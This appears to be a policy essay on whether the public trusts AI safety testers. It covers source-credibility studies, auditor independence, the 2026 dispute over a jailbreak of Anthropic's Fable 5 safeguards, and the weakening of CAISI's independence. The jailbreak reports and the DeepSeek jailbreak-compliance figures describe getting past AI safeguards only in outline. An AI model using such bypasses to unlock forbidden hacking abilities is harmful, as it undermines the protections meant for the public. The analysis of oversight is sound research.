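### Does it matter who is speaking?

In the classic experiment on the subject, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students articles on four topics, including whether an atomic-powered submarine was feasible. They attributed the same text to different sources, telling some students that the submarine article came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper.

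Hovland and Weiss measured opinions before and immediately after the reading. Averaged over the four topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's position was 23% when students generally trusted the source and about 7% when they distrusted it. They remembered the facts about equally well in both cases, so distrust made them less likely to believe the article but didn't stop them from taking it in.

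Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect, and later studies have found it only under certain conditions. Where it does occur, someone who dismisses a report because of who wrote it may come to believe part of it a month later.

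This experiment supports the basic claim that trust in a source makes people accept what it says, at least for a while. But it used sources with extreme reputations, such as *Pravda*, which any American student in 1951 had an opinion of. Most people now have no opinion of METR. The result is also an average over four topics, so it doesn't show whether distrust weakened some conclusions more than others, which is the worked example's more useful prediction.

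### Judging a source by its conclusion

Public inquiries come closer to AI testing. A British minister can respond to a scandal by appointing an outsider, often a judge, to investigate and report. Political scientists have suggested that ministers do this because they expect people to believe a report that clears the government if a judge wrote it. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) tested this idea on 474 UK citizens in July 2004.

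All participants read a newspaper-style story about an invented arthritis drug, Nerpo, which the Department of Health had approved and then been slow to withdraw. Sulitzeanu-Kenan based the story on the real withdrawal of the drug Opren in 1982, after 83 deaths. In the first experiment, half the readers also learned that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. The results did not support the prediction that appointing an inquiry would lead readers to hold the minister less responsible.

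The second experiment, with 240 people, varied both the source and the conclusion. Some people read a verdict from the judge's inquiry, and others read the same words in a political speech. The verdict either cleared the department, on the grounds that nobody could have known of the risk when it approved the drug, or blamed it for a series of mistakes. Because the wording was the same for both sources, any advantage for the inquiry had to come from the institution.

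In Sulitzeanu-Kenan's study, how credible people found an inquiry depended on whether they found its conclusion acceptable. Sulitzeanu-Kenan had expected readers to find the inquiry more credible than the politicians, and its verdict to have more influence on whom they blamed, but the results supported neither expectation.

The judge's failure is striking because the minister, who cleared himself, and the Leader of the Opposition, who blamed him, both had obvious reasons to say what they said. The sample was not representative of Britain, although the results held with and without adjustments for sex and voting intention. The timing may also have mattered, because trust in judge-led inquiries may have been low. That January, Lord Hutton had reported on the death of the government weapons expert David Kelly, and critics had called his report a whitewash.

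Other researchers have found the same habit in how people judge scientists. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed Americans a fictional author with excellent academic credentials and asked whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert on a subject such as climate change. His credentials were always the same, but he described the risk as high to some people and low to others. People were much more likely to call him an expert when his position suited their own cultural outlook.

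The second reader in the worked example did the same thing without making any mistake, so it isn't always bias. She had two uncertain beliefs, one about the system and one about the tester, and the report gave her reason to revise both. If you are looking at your own street and a stranger tells you it has burned down, you should doubt the stranger. Whether it is reasonable to doubt the tester depends on whether the earlier belief deserved so much confidence. A reader who is 80% sure the system is dangerous because she has studied it has better grounds for doubt than one who is equally sure because she saw a frightening film.

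Some reactions go beyond what the example allows. A reassuring report there lowered both readers' belief in danger, if only slightly. If someone becomes *more* convinced of the danger because a tester she distrusts denied it, she needs a further assumption, such as that developers capture testers only when they have something to hide. Without one, she is counting her suspicion twice. An experiment could detect this by asking people about the system and the tester before and after they read the report. Asking only afterwards whether they found the report credible would not be enough.

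An oversight body has to report to people who already have opinions about AI. Many of the Americans who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast may already doubt that AI systems are safe. The more people doubt that a system is safe, the more a report that finds no problems will lower their trust in the body that issued it.

### Labels and safeguards for AI

Research on AI offers only indirect evidence on this question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments. Only 17 dealt with AI ethics and governance, including some purely theoretical work. Biały and colleagues report that, across the literature, trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI systems themselves. However, a survey that finds trust in institutions alongside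 confidence in AI can't show whether trusting an institution made anyone believe a particular result.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, chosen to match the census, about a label certifying that an AI system meets set standards. The label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pass on test results in a simple form, since people who trust a label are relying on a check they haven't seen.

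Kleizen and colleagues found in *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (2023) that telling people about ethical safeguards in government AI projects did little to increase their trust in the projects or support for them. People's existing trust in government and their worries about privacy better predicted their views.

The worked example suggests one reason for the difference. A certification label implies that a third party has looked at the system, while a government describing the safeguards on its own project is giving the reassurance anyone would expect from it. But the two studies also differed in their participants, systems and questions, so comparing their results can't separate these explanations.

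Both studies also tested only favourable findings. Consumers don't normally see an adverse label, because a product that fails carries no label. Researchers could test the worked example's main prediction by adapting the inquiry experiment. They would first ask people how dangerous they think a new model is, then show half of them a reassuring finding and half a warning. Each finding would be attributed at random to UK AISI, METR, the developer or a minister, with the same wording for every source. If the example is right, attributing the finding to the developer should make people much less likely to accept the reassuring version but hardly less likely to accept the warning.

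### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government called Anthropic's newest model a threat to national security, while Anthropic said the flaw was minor. Neither let the public see the evidence, so people had to weigh the two claims without it.

Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in April but kept it from general release because it was so good at hacking. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, released to the public, had strong safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that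 unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Two days after the release, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got round the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving any details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

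#### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic said that day that the flaw was not serious at all. The company said it had seen the technique used to find a few simple, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any trick. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that if regulators applied that standard to everyone, new releases would essentially stop.

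Administration officials described something much worse. A White House spokesperson said that the jailbreak "was very serious" but that the details were classified, according to The Atlantic's *This Is How America Loses the AI Race*. Officials cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency checked Amazon's findings and concluded that the safeguards could be removed.

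The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The order may also have had another reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the order rested partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If so, no test of Fable's safeguards could have resolved the dispute.

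Hardly anyone outside the dispute could judge which of these accounts was right. Four days after the order, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that officials hadn't released much about what Amazon had found (Sy and Hudgins).

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the report, which Anthropic had given her. She thought the researchers had only got the model to do ordinary defensive work. She had relevant credentials, including a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her, so readers who distrusted the company could discount her view.

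Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris said they had not read the report, and presented this as a sign of how convinced they were that nothing in it could justify the harm to defenders. Part of their case didn't depend on the report, since they used rival models every day and knew what those could do. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* lists several models that the signatories thought could reproduce the results. But they had no more evidence than anyone else about whether Amazon had found something worse than the public accounts suggested.

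#### Reasons to suspect both sides

Anyone looking for a motive behind the government's warning could point to its dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". A federal judge found in March that the record supported an inference of illegal retaliation, although an appeals court sided with the government in April, according to eWeek. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some export limits on AI may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

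The administration also judged its critics by their politics. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials regarded a cybersecurity expert whom Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat". The expert's politics may have been a fair reason to expect criticism, but they had no bearing on whether the criticism was right.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the flaw minor. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* made a better argument against the company, which didn't depend on its motives. Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release, so if users could easily get past Fable's safeguards, then by Anthropic's own reasoning the public version might be dangerous too. Whether the flaw was minor therefore depended on how much Amazon's technique unlocked, which the public couldn't see.

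The worked example implies that the most telling evidence in such a dispute comes from people who say the opposite of what would suit them. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so few people would suspect it of inventing a flaw to hurt the company. Its warning was good evidence that the safeguards had failed in some way, but much weaker evidence that the failure was dangerous, because Amazon didn't discuss its findings in public and others gave conflicting accounts of them.

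#### The return of the model

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in addressing the risks of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reported that some agencies had by then decided Fable could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

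Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave the fullest public account of the flaw. It disclosed that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company's statement of 12 June had not mentioned this. Anthropic had since given eight other models the same task, several of them much weaker, and said that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The comparison supports Anthropic's view that the technique gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic chose the models and ran the test itself.

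The company had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests, and within days some users complained that the model had got worse, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

Both sides could claim that the model's return proved them right. A supporter of the order could say that Anthropic had fixed a real problem only under pressure. A critic could say that the government had shut down a product for almost three weeks over something weaker models could do, and had then accepted a filter as a way to back down.

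An independent finding might have helped to decide between them. CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". But CAISI, the best-placed public body, was reportedly under orders not to publish, so its opinion came through the company's summary. A reader who distrusted Anthropic therefore had little more reason to believe CAISI's reassurance than Anthropic's own. Even a reader who believed every word would have learned only that the safeguards were strong, not whether the government had been right to act on 12 June.

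### What Americans made of the dispute

In its June survey, carried out while Fable was still offline, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, the government or Anthropic. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%. Verasight reported this as Americans trusting the government twice as much, which is correct, but the 56% who chose neither may have trusted the two equally, distrusted both or had no opinion.

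Another question was who should have the final say on AI safety when the government and AI companies disagree. Of the respondents, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 36% chose neither.

More people wanted the government to decide than thought it the better judge, so at least 19% of respondents must have given it the final say without naming it as the more trustworthy judge. They may have seen the government as the more legitimate decision-maker, much as people may obey a court whose ruling they think is wrong. Part of the gap could also come from the wording, since one question named Anthropic and the other referred to AI companies in general.

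Party made more difference to whom people trusted to judge safety than to whether they would give the government the final say. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally willing to give the government the final say, at 53% and 52%. On judging safety, Republicans preferred the government to Anthropic by 38% to 9%, the strongest preference of any party group, while their own party was in power. Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, despite the President's attacks on the company. This counts against the idea that people simply side with whoever the opposing party attacks. Democrats may have been more suspicious of a company vouching for its own product than of the administration.

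Neither of Verasight's questions asked whether respondents thought the flaw was serious, or whether they would use Fable once it came back.

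## Independence from companies and from government

In the worked example, a reader who suspected that the tester served the developer had good reason to discount its reassurances. The usual remedy is to make the tester independent. A body is formally independent if it has legal and financial protection from those who might want a different finding, and it is perceived as independent if the public believes it is free of their influence.

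Public trust in a body does not always depend on its independence. The judge in Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment was an outsider, yet British readers found him no more credible than politicians with an obvious stake. For years, most Americans trusted what the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told them about vaccines, although the health secretary could dismiss its vaccine advisers at any time. Few people had reason to notice that the advisers lacked protection until a secretary dismissed them in 2025.

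It also matters whom a body is independent of. The government cannot dismiss METR's staff, but developers decide which models METR can access. CAISI is publicly funded, so no developer can cut its budget, but the White House can remove its director. People might therefore prefer CAISI if they fear corporate influence and METR if they fear political influence.

### Ways to put pressure on a tester

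Anyone who wants a less critical finding can try to influence the tester through its funding, its leadership, its access to models, its right to publish or its staff's career prospects. The table covers four of these.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses its leaders, or the auditor | What gives it access to models | Who can hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU taxpayers | European Commission | The law | European Commission |
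| CAISSI | US taxpayers | The administration | Developers' consent | The administration |
| METR | Donors | METR | Developers' consent | METR, and sometimes the developer |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer's consent | The developer |

For an overseer's independence, the source of its funding matters less than who can cut it off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies owe the fees by law and can't switch to a more lenient regulator. An auditor who needs a client's goodwill to win next year's contract is in a much weaker position, even if the fee is the same.

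A developer may give a tester access on the condition that it can approve what the tester publishes, and readers can take that condition into account only if the tester discloses it. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to approve the post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website.

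Careers are harder to deal with, because developers want to hire the people who can test advanced AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that government testers could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", but these recruits will soon need other jobs, quite possibly with companies whose models they are testing.

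Research on other agencies is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had, on the whole, been tougher in enforcement. They may have been tough to show employers their skill. An AI tester could likewise impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw in its model, but campaigning to ban the model probably wouldn't have the same effect.

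### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, gives unusually direct evidence that an auditor's independence affects the accuracy of its findings. Many polluting factories there already had to get a yearly outside audit, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants over two years.

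Auditors for those plants were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then measured the same pollutants again at a sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Plants audited under the new rules also polluted less.

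Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their main comparison can't show how much each part contributed. A government that copied only the central payment, for example, might not get the same result. The re-measurement may have been essential, because a randomly assigned auditor paid a fixed fee could still save effort by inventing numbers.

Repeating a measurement would also be harder for AI. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but a second AI tester would need the same access to the same version of the model, and testers don't yet agree on how to measure an agent's safety. Still, the main problem in Gujarat was conflict of interest, which AI auditors will also face if developers choose and pay them. The experiment measured only how truthful the audits were, so it doesn't show whether the public noticed these problems or believed the audits.

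### Doctors and drug-company money

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) studied whether physicians' belief in a trial's findings depends on who funded it. They sent American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a government agency), or did not mention funding.

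The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But when a summary disclosed company funding, they rated the same trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. Their odds of prescribing a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. The effect of company funding was similar for strong and weak trials.

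Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published the study, argued in an accompanying editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data instead of its funder. That works for a reader who can see everything that matters about a trial, but a doctor with only a one-page summary can use the funder's identity as evidence about the rest. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), found that company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often than others, and that standard checks for bias didn't explain the difference. It was therefore reasonable for the doctors to discount company-sponsored trials somewhat. If they made a mistake, it was discounting the most rigorous trials about as much as the least rigorous.

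Most people can't judge the method of an AI test, so they are even less able than these doctors to disregard who funded it. I therefore expect developer funding to reduce belief in a reassuring AI finding at least as much, though nobody seems to have tested this. If so, people would trust an excellent audit less than it deserves when a developer paid for it.

### FrontierMath

That penalty gives testers and developers a reason not to disclose funding, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, released it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper only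 after that announcement.

Besides the money, another concern was that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that the institute should have been more open. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

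No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that promise. But people who had taken the 25% as a result on an independent test now had to rely on a verbal agreement between the tester and the company. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, or a different version of the model or set of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that the first score was false.

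Epoch AI embarrassed its own funder by publishing the lower score, which is some evidence that it is independent in practice. It could have defended the benchmark more easily if it had disclosed the funding in November. Readers could then have discounted OpenAI's score a little from the start. Because the disclosure came late, they also had to wonder what else Epoch AI hadn't mentioned.

### The CDC after its advisers were replaced

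Politicians can remove a body's experts in the name of independence, as happened at the CDC. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the agency's vaccine advisory committee. He accused the committee of conflicts of interest and said that a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence. He then chose their replacements, including several critics of existing vaccine policy. In August the administration dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied.

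Public confidence in the CDC didn't recover. KFF, a non-profit that researches health policy, regularly asks Americans whether they trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. In its *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 57% said they did in July 2025, 50% in September and 47% in January 2026. Much of the fall was among Democrats, who had trusted the CDC most, and trust among Republicans didn't rise enough to offset it.

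The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whose advice they would be more likely to accept if the CDC and the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, disagreed about the safety of a vaccine. About twice as many chose the Association as chose the CDC. The Association represents its members' interests, but it is a private body, so Kennedy can't dismiss its leaders.

These polls can't isolate the effect of lost independence. Trust in the CDC had been falling since the pandemic, and in the same months the government changed its advice on vaccines and promoted a disputed link between autism and the painkiller Tylenol. Some people probably stopped trusting the CDC because they disliked its new conclusions, just as Sulitzeanu-Kenan's readers judged the inquiry by its verdict. Others may have trusted it less because Kennedy was divisive. Even so, the results are strong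 evidence that a politician can't raise trust in an expert body by replacing its experts with his own choices, whatever conflicts of interest the old experts had.

### What happened to CAISSI

Far fewer Americans know CAISI than know the CDC, but its recent history is similar. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

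Lutnick also made political use of CAISI's findings. Later in 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In NIST's official release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The measurements may well be right, but a foreign reader who sees a tester's political superior celebrating its results has reason to wonder whether he would have released the opposite ones.

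#### Money and directors

FedScoop reports that the centre had received $10 million in each of three consecutive fiscal years. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million. A tester with so little money depends more on the free access and help that developers choose to give.

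In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, but he held the post for only four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House pushed him out after realising where he had worked, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, and some officials thought the dispute was the real reason, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported. His removal could be defended as protecting the centre from a company's influence, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but the administration could instead have asked him to stay out of decisions about Anthropic.

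His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the beginning that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

#### The halt in publication

The centre's public work shrank over the same months. The Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft in May and removed the announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times story said White House officials had ordered the removal.

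In June, according to the same sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model testing to give more weight to security. The sources also described a struggle over who would control that testing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

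OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers and publicly called for it to have more resources. This may mean that OpenAI respected the centre's expertise, or that it preferred a familiar civilian tester to security officials who might delay its products.

The halt was only partial, since NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The centre had a clear mandate for this, because the president's AI plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But if it publishes its work on foreign models and keeps its work on American ones private, people may think it promotes American industry, however careful its measurements are.

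Members of Congress from both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June, as Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows, although the Associated Press later dated the lawmakers' questions to August. He argued that publication helped America compete. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick about the missing director and about results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026), the centre had stopped releasing such results, which the DeepSeek evaluation had included.

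#### Closer to the White House

In October, the news site The Information reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the three CAISSI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The site also reported that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

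The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the request. The October report, which cited a White House official, makes the account more plausible. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry, but neither report describes a case of this.

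There is a serious argument for the new arrangement, because even an independent tester doesn't protect anyone if it is ignored. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The centre had lacked influence where it was. Its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to block Mythos and Fable. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the White House did not include the centre in Gold Eagle, a programme it launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities.

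A testing body can be close to government and still have its findings published. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in Transformer's view the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. Developers' safety documents still list the vulnerabilities it finds.

I worry more about who can dismiss CAISSI's officials and hold back their reports than about where the officials are based. The White House did both in 2026. Writing the centre into law, as Obernolte proposes, would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't prevent a repeat of 2026 unless the law also protected the director's job and the right to publish. Most Americans have probably never heard of CAISSI, so these events may have done little damage to public trust in it so far. But anyone who dislikes its next finding, whether reassuring or adverse,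 now has a good reason to doubt it.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 gives much of the checking to auditors hired by the developers. The companies that signed it were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It commits them to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it should give people more confidence, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reported.

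The first deadlines were set at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA, the companies agreed that by the end of that month they would form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce controls on their models. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" for their board committees to meet by the same date. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it settled the standards the auditor would check. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor any of this.

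Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. None of the accord's four commitments requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

#### What auditors think of it

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from potential auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord encouraging but complains that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then be paid to approve them. It could also agree to examine only a few harmless matters, and customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their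 commercial relationships and independent reviews of their work.

Her article discloses that Schellman, the company she runs, sells accredited AI audits. Strict entry requirements would help Schellman against cheaper competitors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor's call for rules, makes this interest explicit by arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

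The auditors could be right whatever their motive, and the evidence from Gujarat supports their main worry, but it also suggests that their remedy may not be enough. A qualified, accredited auditor who discloses every commercial relationship still depends on the developer for the next contract. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. None of Desai's proposals would stop AI developers from doing so.

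#### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

Illinois's audit law improves on the accord by preventing developers from dropping audits when they become inconvenient. But audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, and auditors still gave clean reports to most of the factories that exceeded the particulate limit. Even when the law requires an audit, its accuracy depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor.

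Another proposal is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his own company to it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months and might catch problems that a visiting auditor with a week's access would miss.

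The evaluator would also spend those months among the people she was checking, in a building she could enter only with their permission. Nuclear regulation offers a partial solution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants full-time, but moves them to a different site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Those inspectors work for the regulator, and a plant's owner can't make them leave. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's promise has no such protection unless her contract provides it.

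A closer copy of the Gujarat reform would need someone other than the developers to assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and repeat a sample of their tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from that month that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models with input from the industry. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Such a body could stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but the industry as a whole might still influence it.

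The Great American AI Act would instead have CAISSI license and oversee the auditors, as Transformer explains. That could make the auditors less dependent on developers. But if the White House still controlled CAISSI's leadership, it would also have influence over the auditors' licences.

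## Transparency about methods, evidence and doubt

If auditors working under the White House accord published their findings, readers could check the work itself for signs of pressure instead of guessing from who paid for it. Verasight found that most Americans want AI companies to publish the results of safety tests, but people who want to see a report may not trust its author more after reading it.

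An oversight body can disclose how it works, why it reached a conclusion, what data it relied on, and how unsure it is. A tester that clears a new model, for example, could publish its test procedure, explain why it thinks the remaining weaknesses are minor, release transcripts of the tests, and estimate the chance that it missed something serious. Researchers have run experiments on all four kinds of disclosure, but with governments, regulators and official statistics instead of AI testers.

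### Showing how a body works

*The effect of transparency in trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports similar experiments on 381 students in the Netherlands and 279 in South Korea. The Dutch students read a local government website about air pollution, and the Koreans read a national one about identity theft. Depending on the group, the website gave a full account of how officials had reached a decision, a balanced description of a policy's strengths and weaknesses, or the policy's good or bad results. Control groups saw no website. Everyone then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on that issue from 1 to 5.

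| What the website disclosed | Dutch rating of competence: control group | Dutch readers | Korean rating of competence: control group | Korean readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account of a decision | 3.38 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 1.73* |
| Strengths and weaknesses of a policy | 3.22 | 3.02 | 2.37 | 1.97* |
| Good results | 3.15 | 3.23 | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Bad results | 3.15 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 1.87* |

*Statistically significant difference from the control group.

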